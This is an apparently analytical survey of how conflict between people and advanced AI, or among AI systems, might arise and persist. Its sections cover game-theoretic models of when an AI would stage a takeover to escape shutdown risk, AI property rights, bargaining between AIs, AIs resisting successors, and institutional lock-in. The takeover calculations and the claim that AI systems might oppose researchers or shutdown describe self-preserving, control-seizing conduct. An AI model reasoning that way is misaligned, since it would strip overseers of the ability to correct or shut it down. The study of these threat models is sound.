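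The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that the problem of superintelligence is political rather than technological. He thinks attempts to control a superintelligent agent rest on doubtful assumptions about how intelligent agents behave, and might cause the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. He proposes that people try to establish peaceful relations with it instead. Whether this could work depends on what the agent would gain from peace.

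### When confrontation would pay

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates this for a single AI system. In each round, the system earns a reward of 1 for doing its work, and people may shut it down for good with probability p. The system values a reward one round later at a fraction γ of the same reward now, so a γ close to 1 means that it is patient. If it always cooperates, its expected total is 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If it takes control from people, it pays a single cost C and misses one round's reward, but then earns 1 in every later round with no risk of shutdown. It gains from confrontation if C is below

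C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With a γ of 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown in each round, C* is 48.75, so the system would give up almost 49 rounds of reward to remove that risk. With a γ of 0.9 and a 10 percent risk, it would give up fewer than four.

Saklakov then considers how people would respond. If the system would gain from confrontation, or lose nothing by it, people who understand this will shut it down first, so trust cannot last. Peace is stable only if the system would be worse off fighting and people know it. He concludes that developers must build AI systems whose values make confrontation unattractive, or constrain them so strongly that fighting would leave them worse off.

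The model may overstate the likelihood of conflict because it assumes that takeover always succeeds and that p never changes. In the model, people cannot offer the system anything, not even a lower risk of shutdown. The table below keeps γ at 0.99 and varies p. The last column allows for a failed takeover, assuming that an attempt reduces the system's payoff by 1 and that the system gets nothing after a failure.

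| Risk of shutdown per round | Value of cooperating | Highest cost worth paying if success is certain | Chance of success needed if the cost is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.8 | 82.2 | 18% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 48.8 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 | 93% |
| 0.01% | 99.0 | None | Confrontation never pays |

A threat of shutdown can therefore provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. If the risk of shutdown were 5 percent a round, the system would attempt a takeover with less than a one-in-five chance of success, whereas at 0.1 percent it would need to be almost sure of succeeding. People could avoid conflict with a system whose values they had failed to get right if they used the off-switch rarely enough.

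That has a drawback, since people need the off-switch to correct a system that goes wrong. They would also have to convince the system that the risk would stay low, and a later government or company board might change its mind. The system's patience matters too. If γ is 0.999, a risk of 0.1 percent is again enough to make a takeover attractive when its odds of success are slightly better than even. Saklakov expects the incentives of a complex AI system to be extremely hard to compute, so people may not be able to tell whether a system would cooperate. They could shut down one that would have cooperated, or trust one that would not.

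### Rights, property and contracts

People could also make peace more attractive by trading with AI systems. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights for this purpose, and he and the legal scholar Peter Salib develop the proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that people and AI systems with conflicting goals would by default face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other. A right not to be harmed needlessly, like the one many countries give animals, would change little. Rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages would allow a long series of small exchanges. Neither side would risk much in any one exchange, and both would lose all the later exchanges if they went to war.

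In Saklakov's model, trade would raise the reward for cooperating. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, the risk of shutdown is 1 percent, and a takeover is certain to succeed but loses the system 1 unit of reward. For the system to prefer cooperating, each round of cooperation would have to be worth about 1.95 times as much to it as a round of acting alone. That might be realistic while AI systems need people to run power stations, build chips and maintain data centres, but it becomes less realistic as robots start doing that work.

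The main objection to relying on trade is that it might not last. In an earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, quoted in Turchin and Denkenberger's *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, rational agents trade only as long as they gain more from it than from taking resources by force. Owning property would also let AI systems accumulate wealth and, with it, power. Rights could therefore keep the peace for a time but leave AI systems more dangerous when it ended. They would be most valuable if people used that time to learn how to build AI systems whose goals they could trust.

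Robin Hanson has more confidence in the law. Chalmers worried that superintelligent systems would compete with people for things of value and act on values people do not share. Hanson replied that older generations have always had these worries about younger ones. The young eventually become more capable than the old and could take their property, and they usually abandon some of their ancestors' loyalties. Yet in rich countries, people save while they work and live on their savings in old age. Younger strangers mostly honour their claims to those savings, although fraud, taxes and inflation reduce what they receive.

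Hanson therefore recommends strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. People could save for a future in which machines do most of the work, and even pay later generations to preserve particular values. Their more capable descendants would hesitate to break such contracts, because doing so could weaken the law that their own dealings depend on. Hanson considers this easier and safer than trying to prove that every future AI system will have the right values.

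The comparison has limits, because retired people vote, and many of the people who support them are their own children or expect to be old one day. A society can also enforce contracts among its members while breaking its promises to outsiders, as the United States did in the nineteenth century when it broke treaties with Native American nations. AI systems might likewise keep a reliable law of contract for themselves and exclude people from it. Hanson accepts that his approach could fail in some scenarios, and that faster growth could lead generations with much wider differences in ability to coexist. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme case.

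### Whether AI systems would fight each other

If no developer gets far ahead, several powerful AI systems could exist at once. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that if 1,000 teams each succeeded at a random time in the same year, the second would typically follow the first by about eight hours. They accept that far fewer teams are trying to build general AI. But a team that heard of a rival's success might start its own self-improvement loop before it was ready, which would make several simultaneous intelligence explosions more likely.

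Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI system with goals covering the whole world would have a reason to arm itself against rivals, even if its goals were benevolent. They compare this with communism, whose followers aimed to improve workers' lives and built a military empire to protect the project. How much an AI would arm depends on how many rivals it had and how fast it improved. A system far ahead of its rivals might win almost without a struggle, but they think a smaller gap in power could lead to a more violent conflict.

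Intelligence might not prevent catastrophic conflict, even though systems this capable should notice that a deal would be better for them than a war. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) gives two reasons. Capable agents may still fail to avoid what the paper calls a costly conflict, one whose outcome is worse for every party than some other outcome they could have had. Or the conflict may harm only people, in which case the AI systems have little reason to avoid it.

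Capable agents can fail by making commitments too early. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −10. When neither can commit in advance, in one equilibrium each drives straight 10 percent of the time, so they crash in 1 percent of games.

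In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel does better, because the other driver then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they will crash. An AI system, or the people who run it, might likewise commit early to carrying out a threat unless others meet its demands. Greater intelligence does not remove the incentive to do this, because the advantage goes to whoever commits first. The ability to modify its own code could help a system make a commitment it cannot undo.

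Carrying out a threat that has failed is wasteful, because it usually hurts the party that made it. The Center is exploring "surrogate goals" as a remedy. Designers would give an AI an extra goal that it cares about as much as its original ones, but that does no real harm if it is thwarted. An extortionist could then threaten the surrogate goal instead, and nothing of real value would be lost if the bargaining failed. This works only if threateners find the surrogate as good a target as the original goals.

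The main counterargument is that AI systems could verify each other's promises in ways that people cannot. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. In the simplest solution, a program cooperates only if the other program is identical to it. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another. But cooperation fails if the programs differ at all, even in ways irrelevant to the game.

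Oesterheld's more robust program cooperates 1 percent of the time without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating further, which leads both to cooperate. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version of the game, each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. A program that always defects therefore averages only about 1.03 against Oesterheld's, instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

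These results show that transparency can make cooperation rational even in a game played once, but they are far from showing that superintelligences could make a treaty. A system would need to know that the code it has seen is the code its rival runs, and to understand what that code will do. Today's AI systems store what they have learned in billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. The Center adds that transparency can make matters worse in Chicken, because a driver gains from throwing out the steering wheel only if the other driver can see it.

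Similar goals may not be enough either. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two AI systems that provide a service together, each choosing a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The quality of the service is the lower of the two levels. Each system's payoff is that quality, plus 4 if it chose the lower level or 2 if they chose the same. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but a system that drops to 6 gets 10. A system gains by dropping one level from any shared level above 0, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2. Both systems care mostly about quality, yet the service they provide has none. This is a failure of cooperation rather than a conflict, because neither system tried to harm the other.

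Two AI systems could resolve a conflict most completely by merging, which means building a joint successor that pursues both sets of goals. If one system had a 60 percent chance of winning a war, its goals could get 60 percent of the weight, and both would avoid the damage of fighting. No separate parties would remain to break the agreement. But each system would have to check that the successor had the agreed goals, and people have not yet solved that problem for the AI systems they build.

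Conflict between AI systems would also be impossible if only one of them held power. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that, at first sight, a single actor would reduce the risk of conflict once it had become dominant. But it doesn't conclude that concentrating power is safer overall, because historical research on the balance of power gives no simple answer. An actor's rise to dominance could also provoke conflict.

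### A successor as a rival

An AI system may have reason not to create a successor if it cannot be sure of the successor's goals. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2017), formalises this argument for an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would benefit from the power to seize more resources. The key assumption is that this AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs that specialise in particular tasks. An AI that specialised in gaining power would become stronger than the paperclip AI and keep the resources it gained, so the paperclip AI leaves it switched off. The paperclip AI therefore gets resources only through voluntary trade, and its existence leaves people no worse off.

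The paperclip AI would still switch on research AIs, because in the model they have no power to take anything. Under this argument, only recursive self-improvement that seeks power directly would end. The argument's weak point is the sharp line it draws between research and power, since better research can lead to better weapons and more wealth. Gans also acknowledges that the argument does not apply if an AI can improve itself while remaining a single agent with the same goals, because it then creates no rival and has no reason to hold back.

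Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, drops Gans's assumptions and reaches a broader conclusion. Suppose training rewards an AI for making paperclips, and the AI comes to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. The first system then faces a stronger competitor for metal. It would be no safer retraining itself, because its later self could end up with different goals. Even an exact copy could become a rival if each system valued only the metal it bent itself.

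Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which three abilities appear: seeing this danger, improving itself, and controlling what its successors want. Salib thinks they will probably appear in that order, because each is harder than the last. Most people can understand why a misaligned AI might be dangerous, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will plateau for a time around human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

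Salib's argument depends heavily on that condition. People decide whether to train the next model, and they can direct AI agents to do most of the work without asking whether the agents would choose a successor. Progress has not levelled off since 2024, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests a speed-up. Salib can reply that people still run the process, but then his argument offers little reassurance about the form of self-improvement that companies practise. The argument would matter more under what Ball calls strong recursion.

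Competition could also lead an AI to build a successor it feared, because it might fear a rival's successor even more. The two AIs would then be in the same position as the players in Conitzer's game. Salib thinks AI systems could escape this situation more easily than people, since there might be only a few of them at first and they might be able to read each other's code. The second advantage relies on a kind of verification that is still fragile in theory.

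If Salib is right about AI systems' motives, these systems would have reason to oppose human researchers who tried to build better ones. They would share people's fear of a misaligned superintelligence, and people tend to stop running old models when new ones arrive. The same motives that would make a fast loop less likely could therefore cause conflict between people and AI systems.

Goldstein expects AI systems to demand the right to improve themselves, and sees no obvious compromise on that point. But systems that feared their successors would want a limit on new capabilities as much as many people do, so the two sides could agree on one. Both would have a reason to keep the agreement until one of them learned how to control a successor's goals. That side could then safely start improving AI again, and the other would have to decide whether to stop it.

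## Whether such a conflict would last

If people and AI systems limited new capabilities only until one side no longer needed the limit, their conflict would pause and might later resume. Such recurring conflict would count as lasting, as the fourth premise requires. Writers who predict a struggle over AI seldom defend this premise separately. De Garis, for example, forecasts billions of deaths, but in a single war.

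### A lead that frightens rivals without defeating them

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a student paper at the Canadian Forces College, Grieve (2018) predicts that AI will first increase conflict and then end it. In Grieve's account, automation will make many workers redundant and shift power unevenly between countries, causing unrest and war. Armies will adopt autonomous weapons because these react faster than soldiers, and states will then race to build a superintelligence. Grieve expects that whoever builds one first will have a "winner-take-all weapon system", which will end human conflict.

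The last step holds only if the winner's lead is decisive. Lasting conflict requires a smaller lead, and how much smaller depends on how quickly the leader can use it. In the earlier example of two developers three months apart, the rival eventually reached the same ceiling as the leader. If the leader needed one month to turn its research into a way of disarming the rival, the conflict would end almost at once. If it needed a year, the rival would catch up first, and both could still fight.

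The leader also has to find its opponents. The United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power within about two months in late 2001, but the Taliban hid among the population and in Pakistan, fought far superior American forces for twenty years and retook Kabul in 2021. AI might make guerrillas much easier to find, since it could search phone records, camera footage and satellite images on a scale no intelligence service can match today. But an AI system could be harder to find than a guerrilla, because a copy of it can sit unused on a few disks.

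### What would keep a conflict going

If the leader fails to disarm its rivals and its own progress then levels off, as in the last of Ord's phases, the followers catch up and several parties of similar strength face each other again. This seems to favour lasting conflict, but it also removes the cause of war that looked most serious earlier, a large and rapid shift in power. Once everyone's progress has levelled off, nobody expects to be much weaker next year, so nobody gains by attacking now to prevent it.

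Fear would return if the ceiling turned out to be temporary. For instance, the limits of silicon chips might set the ceiling, and someone might later find a better material. Each such discovery would start another intelligence explosion with a new leader, and rivals would again have to decide whether to strike before it was too late. A series of explosions with pauses between them is therefore more likely to produce lasting conflict than a single explosion followed by a permanent plateau.

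Promises that nobody can check could also prolong a conflict. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the United Nations required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Inspectors destroyed a great deal, but Iraq obstructed them and could not convince the American government that nothing was left. The war had lasted about six weeks, but the dispute over compliance went on for twelve years, with repeated bombing, until the United States led an invasion and found no stockpiles. A state that gave up its most advanced AI would have a harder time proving it. Inspectors can count centrifuges and sample soil, but to verify that an AI was gone they would have to show that no copy of a file survived anywhere. They would do better to monitor the chips needed to run the system, since a hidden copy is of little use without them.

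A third possible cause is that defence becomes stronger than attack. On the Western Front in the First World War, machine guns, barbed wire and railways let each side stop the other's offensives, and the war there lasted four years. Yet a state that expects its attack to fail has less reason to begin one, so strong defences make wars rarer as well as longer. If wars became four times as long, the total time spent fighting would double if there were half as many of them, but fall by more than half if there were a tenth as many. Whether strong defences deter an attack also depends on what leaders believe. In 1914 many European generals thought attack had the advantage, so they entered a long war expecting a short one.

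### Distance and the settlement of space

Distance in space could protect rivals from each other even if no defence on Earth could. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists races to seize resources beyond Earth among the problems rapid AI progress could bring. Machines could settle other star systems long before people could travel there.

The philosopher Phil Torres concluded in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018) that settling the universe could make human extinction more likely. John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) reconstructs the argument from a longer article by Torres. Hobbes thought that people without a common ruler fight over scarce goods, out of fear, and for a reputation that deters others. Torres argues that no ruler could keep the peace across space. Settlers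 living far apart would evolve, or redesign themselves, into species that did not understand each other. Messages would take too long for shared institutions to work, and future weapons might be so destructive that deterrence would fail.

Danaher points out that this reasoning shows only that we cannot rule out a war in space, not that one is likely. He also thinks isolation would reduce conflict, because colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight over. He asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing.

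*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, adds physical and military objections. By its calculation, scattering the stars of our galaxy would take tens of millions of years and the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Sun-like stars. An invading fleet would face defenders who had far better information and supplies and could concentrate their forces far more easily. If the defenders were losing, they could destroy whatever the invaders had come for. Anyone who only wanted resources could go to one of the billions of undefended stars.

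The reply is less convincing in predicting that beings who no longer evolve by natural selection will lose the aggression it produced, and in putting the burden of proof on those who think other motives would cause wars. The bargaining theory of war does not depend on aggression, since calm and calculating parties can also face a commitment problem.

Distance would make promises harder to trust. A settlement 100 light years from its rival sees the rival as it was a century ago, and an answer to any question takes 200 years. If the rival could go through an intelligence explosion in months, it might become overwhelmingly stronger before anyone else noticed. But distance would also discourage attack. A fleet sent to stop the explosion would need more than a century to arrive, and would then face whatever the rival had built in the meantime. The two sides could therefore fear each other for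 millions of years with hardly any fighting.

War is easier to imagine within the solar system. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people should give up most plans for settling space, at least for some centuries. Milligan writes in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (2024) that one of Deudney's main worries is that a Mars colony would eventually turn on Earth in a war large enough to threaten civilisation. Another is that someone will use asteroid-deflection technology to aim asteroids at Earth. Deudney also expects frontiers to be violent, and he expects settlers who have grown apart from Earth to feel little reluctance to harm its people.

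The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* replies that asteroids make poor weapons. A suitable one might not come near its target for hundreds of years, changing its path can take decades, and any programme that protects Earth from natural impacts would probably detect the diversion. Nuclear warheads are easier to hide and aim. Settlements in orbit would be fragile, so their residents would have reason to avoid provocations. But the article concedes that nobody can tell whether settling space would make war more or less common. Milligan likewise sees no compelling reason to think that space will either solve familiar political problems or make them radically worse.

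Mars is between 55 million and 401 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes. According to the reply to Torres, delays of minutes or hours are trivial for government, and delays of years or decades are comparable to those that ancient empires coped with. Only much longer delays would have the effects Torres describes. Governments on Earth and Mars could therefore inspect each other, trade and make treaties much as states do now, and they could also fight. Settling the solar system would add parties to a conflict over AI and make it harder for any one of them to disarm the rest, but it would give them few new reasons to fight.

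### Conquest and enforced agreement

Conquest is the most obvious way for a conflict to end. If an AI leader conquered its rivals, lasting conflict would follow only if the victors quarrelled among themselves, as the Allies did after 1945.

Advanced AI might also let rivals make binding commitments and could help monitor arms control, as Rendall and colleagues mention. In the earlier example, two states went to war because the rising state could not commit to handing over 0.2 of the prize in the second period. If both states had built an AI system that controlled the prize and would hand over that 0.2 whatever either of them later wanted, the declining state could expect 1.2 from peace and 1.1 from war, so it would keep the peace.

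Such a system would have to be strong enough to resist the rising state after its rise. Both sides would need to be sure that the system had no hidden loyalty, which runs into the same difficulty as agreements between AI agents that read each other's code. If it could overrule every state on every question, it would be a singleton, and a mistake in its design might be impossible to correct. The two states could reduce this danger by giving it power over only one thing, such as the supply of advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues note that binding commitments would create opportunities for coercion as well as cooperation. A state that could irrevocably commit itself to attack unless it got its way could make a stronger threat than any government can today.

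The states would also have to agree early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that deals to share power after human-level AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. Beforehand, nobody knows for certain who will lead, so each party has a reason to insure itself against losing. Afterwards, a deal would require the leader to give something up. An intelligence explosion would also leave less time to negotiate. The Cuban missile crisis took thirteen days, and would have lasted about 31 hours if events had moved ten times as fast. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within a day.

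### Abundance and what stays scarce

Rivals might lose interest in fighting if AI made everyone rich. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a possible future with enough material abundance to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. Rendall and colleagues report the related hope that scarcity could largely stop causing conflict.

In a simple model, two states each own half of the world's wealth, and either can fight for all of it. War destroys 20 percent of the total, the winner takes the rest, and the loser is left with 1 unit, just enough to survive. Each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a state, so going from 1 unit to 2 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If total wealth before the war is W, a state gains from fighting only if its chance of winning is above ln(W/2)/ln(0.8W).

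Suppose instead that the states care about rank. Being on top is worth 1, equality is worth 0.5, being subordinate is worth 0, and fighting a war subtracts 0.1. A state then gains more from fighting than from accepting equality if its chance of winning is above 60 percent, no matter how rich the world is.

| Total wealth | Chance of winning needed if states want wealth | Chance of winning needed if states want rank |
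|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 97% | 60% |

Abundance makes a war for wealth less attractive because each side has more to lose and gains relatively little by taking the other's share, but it does nothing to prevent a war for rank. Even in the middle column, abundance would not deter a state certain of winning, so it offers little protection against a leader with a decisive advantage.

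Several writers doubt that AI could end scarcity. The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal studies goods whose supply is hard or impossible to increase, such as unspoilt nature, housing in cities, attractive jobs and high status, and the conflicts over who gets them. The economist Fred Hirsch called some of these goods "positional", because their value to one person depends on how much others have. AI could build many more houses, but only a limited number would fit in the most desirable places. Rendall and colleagues cite Tyssedal's forthcoming article *The Mirage of Abundance* as the opposing view to their more hopeful sources.

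Economists reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that some goods will always be scarce in the economist's sense, meaning that their price is above zero. For example, people value an original artwork over a nearly perfect copy partly because its uniqueness makes it a sign of status. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which one good becomes very cheap to reproduce and another stays fixed in supply. Falling costs do not by themselves bring abundance, because demand can grow until it reaches the limit set by the fixed good. Everyone can consume a great deal while access to the fixed good stays concentrated among its owners. Abolishing money would change who had a claim on that good but would not increase its supply.

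States also compete for positional goods. Only one state can be the strongest, and only one government can have final authority over Taiwan or Jerusalem. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* adds that control of an asset can matter beyond the income it brings, which applies strongly to chip factories and the most capable AI systems. Even a very rich government might fear whoever controlled them.

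Abundance could still reduce conflict despite this objection. Many wars have involved land, oil or food, and AI could make all of these cheaper or easier to replace. Wealth would also let one state compensate another for accepting a lower rank, as long as the other trusted that the payments would continue. The United States replaced Britain as the leading power without a war between them, and the two grew richer together. A peaceful outcome is less likely between rivals who each regard the other's rule as intolerable.

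### How advanced AI could keep an institution stable

Conquest or a binding agreement could end a conflict for a generation without ending it for good, because all empires and treaties so far have decayed. A regime with a 1 percent chance of collapse each year has a 37 percent chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk of about 1 in 1.4 million.

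In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution built on advanced AI could competently pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it will happen or would be good. Their case depends on several mechanisms, each of which removes a familiar cause of decay.

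The people who run institutions forget or distort the founders' aims. Computers can prevent this by storing several digital copies of the aims and repairing any corrupted copy to match the majority. If three copies each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption between checks, the chance that two are corrupted before the next check is about 3 in a trillion. More copies would lower it further.

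Even a perfectly preserved text can change its meaning when people apply it to new circumstances, as the long arguments over the American constitution show. An institution's founders could therefore also store AI systems that understood their aims in detail, or perhaps detailed simulations of their own brains. Later officials could start up an unchanged copy and ask it to judge a new case.

Leaders also die, and their successors want different things. Software doesn't age, so an AI system that carried out the institution's aims could run indefinitely or be replaced by an exact copy. It might still change as it learned, so the institution could regularly compare it with an earlier version, or restart it from that version with only the new information it needed. Many systems could also check each other's work, which would make it harder for one whose aims had changed to act alone.

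If AI systems replaced soldiers, officials and workers, as in the coups discussed earlier, a population that had turned against the regime could not bring it down through strikes or mutinies. Natural disasters would threaten an institution less if it kept copies of its systems in many places, including beyond Earth. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman deal with the last danger, outside enemies, by assuming that the institution starts with overwhelming power, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it.

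The weakest step requires AI systems to pursue exactly the goals their builders intended, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. If the goals were wrong, perfect copying would preserve the builders' mistakes, and independent checks could fail too if every system shared the same hidden flaw. But none of the other mechanisms needs a scientific breakthrough comparable to inventing the AI itself, and an institution that lasted only a thousand years would outlive nearly every government in history.

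The argument also assumes that someone has already won or that everyone has agreed, so it describes what could follow a conflict. Under some conditions, though, the same mechanisms could preserve a war. When the Second World War ended in 1945, the Japanese officer Hiroo Onoda was under orders to keep fighting in the Philippine jungle, and he did so until his former commander travelled there to relieve him in 1974. If two rival powers gave their AI systems permanent instructions to weaken the other side, the systems might continue after everyone who cared about the quarrel was dead, but only if neither could defeat the other and they could not or would not make a deal.

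A locked-in regime might have no wars, but few people would call every such regime peaceful. The peace researcher Johan Galtung distinguished negative peace, the absence of violence, from positive peace, in which people also live under just arrangements. If a small group locked in its rule and nobody could resist, people would refrain from fighting only because resistance was hopeless, and the regime could mistreat them for as long as it lasted. They also could not rely on the regime eventually ending, which is the usual remedy for bad government.

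*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* objects to preventing war by suppressing differences between people, arguing that the worst atrocities in history, such as the Holocaust and Stalin's purges, came from attempts to impose uniformity. But lock-in need not impose uniformity, since states could lock in a ban on aggressive war and leave people free to disagree about everything else. Even a good rule might prove wrong in a way they did not foresee, though, and the more firmly they had locked it in, the harder it would be to change.

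### How long wars and rivalries have lasted

Wars between states have mostly been short. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), Fearon and David Laitin counted 25 wars between states from 1945 to 1999, with a median duration of just under three months. Over the same period they counted about 127 civil wars, with a median duration of about six years. In a civil war the weaker side can often survive by hiding, whereas a state's army and capital are easy to find.

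*Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer Than Others?* (Fearon 2004) found that wars that began as coups or popular revolutions in the capital tended to be short, because one side usually won or collapsed quickly. Wars in which rebels earned much of their money from contraband such as opium, cocaine or diamonds had an estimated median duration of about 28 years, compared with 6 years for other civil wars. Wars between a minority on a country's periphery and state-backed settlers were also very long.

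These long wars are puzzling, because after ten or twenty years both sides should have a fair idea of each other's strength. Fearon explains them as a commitment problem. A government that is temporarily weak may offer a region autonomy, but the rebels expect it to take the autonomy back once it recovers, so they keep fighting. In this model, the war continues because the government's strength keeps rising and falling, which supports the suggestion above that repeated bursts of AI progress would be more dangerous than one.

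If a small group used AI to seize a government, the struggle would centre on a capital and a few data centres, and the history of coups suggests it would soon be over. But opponents who escaped with their own AI systems, chips and a source of income would be more like the rebels in Fearon's long wars.

Hostility between states can last much longer than their wars. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (2000), Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz define an enduring rivalry as at least six militarised disputes between the same two states over at least twenty years. A militarised dispute is a threat, display or use of force, so a rivalry can endure without a war. Of the 1,166 pairs of rivals they found between 1816 and 1992, only 63 (about 5 percent) had enduring rivalries, but those 63 accounted for about half of the wars. Most pairs of states that come into conflict therefore soon stop, though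 a few return to it repeatedly.

Diehl and Goertz also found that enduring rivalries usually begin, and often end, soon after a major political shock such as a world war, a revolution or a large change in the distribution of power. An intelligence explosion would be a shock of this kind. It could start rivalries that last for decades, or end existing ones, as the collapse of the Soviet Union ended the Cold War. Shocks have been frequent since 1816, so some rivalries would have begun or ended soon after one by chance.

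None of these figures gives a probability for a conflict over AI. They describe parties made up of people, who get tired, grow old and vote governments out. If machines did the fighting, some of the pressure that ends wars would disappear, though the cost of chips and electricity would remain. The conflict might also move faster, so that the equivalent of a six-year war took a few months and ended before the transition did. The research is more useful for identifying the conditions that prolong conflict. Parties would be slow to settle, whether they were people or machines, if they could survive without winning, had a steady income and expected the balance of power to keep changing.

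### Four cases

How long a conflict over AI would last depends mainly on whether one party is clearly ahead and whether attack or defence has the advantage. The table applies only if some kind of conflict has begun.

| | Attack favoured | Defence favoured |
|---|---|---|
| **One clear leader** | The leader can disarm the others quickly. Conflict is short, and lock-in may follow. It lasts only if opponents or copies of their AI systems stay hidden. | The leader can't disarm the others and relies on sanctions, threats and sabotage. Low-level conflict can last, as it has between the United States and North Korea, until the others catch up or accept their position. |
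| **Several rivals** | Each fears a surprise attack and has a reason to strike first. Wars are likely and destructive. They end with one winner or with general exhaustion, and can recur if several parties survive and rebuild. | All-out war is rarer, but nobody can win one quickly. Repeated crises, sabotage and limited fighting can continue for decades, as they have between India and Pakistan. |

Lasting conflict is most likely in the bottom right, mostly well below the level of total war. The world could also move from one case to another. For example, a leader might miss its chance to disarm its rivals while attack had the advantage, then face several well-defended equals once progress had levelled off.

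## Conflict as a cause of social change

Conflict theorists in sociology would consider both the harm done by decades of crises and limited fighting over AI and the new institutions that came out of the fighting, while most people would count only the harm. These theorists suspect that in a society without open struggle, the weaker side may have lost the means to resist.

### Marx, Simmel, Coser and Dahrendorf

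In Karl Marx's account, new technology changes how goods are produced, which creates a new class of people held back by existing laws and property rules. They fight the class that benefits from those rules until the rules change. Marx thought factory owners had displaced the landed aristocracy in this way, and he expected industrial workers to displace the owners and eventually create a society without classes. The argument about AI shares his first two steps, in which a new technology shifts power and the shift causes conflict. Marx was more interested in the third step, in which the conflict produces new institutions.

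The German sociologist Georg Simmel did not expect conflict to end. As Nicholas Spykman explains in *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, Simmel thought a group needs some disharmony as well as harmony to have a definite organisation. He held that an entirely harmonious group could not exist in practice and would have no structure or life of its own.

In *The Functions of Social Conflict*, Coser (1956) developed Simmel's ideas by asking when conflict helps a group. He concluded that conflict can create unity, or restore it when hostile feelings threaten the group. This works best when the parties disagree about particular interests but accept the same basic rules. For example, a strike over pay can end in a contract that both sides keep, while a fight over whether the company should exist is much harder to settle. Two states that each expect the other to use AI to destroy its rival's system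 of government would be closer to the second case.

In *Out of Utopia*, Dahrendorf (1958) attacked fellow sociologists who described society as a system in balance. He compared their theories to literary utopias, from Plato's *Republic* to Orwell's *1984*, in which everyone accepts the same values and nothing upsets the design. He argued that no real society is like this. No society has reached complete agreement without a secret police, he wrote, and even police can keep conflict hidden only for a limited time. In a book published the following year, he traced conflict to authority. In every organisation some people give orders and others have to obey, so he concluded that abolishing private property would not end conflict, contrary to Marx's hope.

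People cite these writers in support of three claims that need different evidence:

- **Conflict causes social change.** A few well-documented cases are enough to show that it sometimes does.
- **Social change needs conflict.** One major change without conflict would refute this.
- **The change is good.** To show this, one has to compare the result with what would have happened otherwise, count the costs, and decide what matters.

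All four writers believed that conflict causes change. Marx came closest to saying that change needs conflict, at least when one ruling class replaces another, and he thought the process led to a better society. Coser claimed that conflict had benefits only under certain conditions. Dahrendorf valued conflict as a source of freedom and new ideas but wanted rules to keep it from becoming violent.

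Conflict theory is also too easy to confirm, because every society has disputes and anyone can find one that came before a given change. Dahrendorf quoted the economist Milton Friedman's complaint about theories that no observed fact could contradict, and a conflict theorist who counts every disagreement is open to the same complaint. Better evidence comes from researchers who measured particular kinds of conflict and checked what followed.

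### War and the making of states

The American sociologist Charles Tilly wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war". In his account, European rulers fought to check or overcome their rivals, and from about 1490 their armies, cannon and fortresses became much more expensive. To pay for them, rulers had to borrow, count their subjects, and build offices that could tax people directly instead of through local lords. Rulers who raised money well could conquer those who did not. Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 independent political units in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. He stressed that rulers did not set out to create national states and rarely foresaw that they would.

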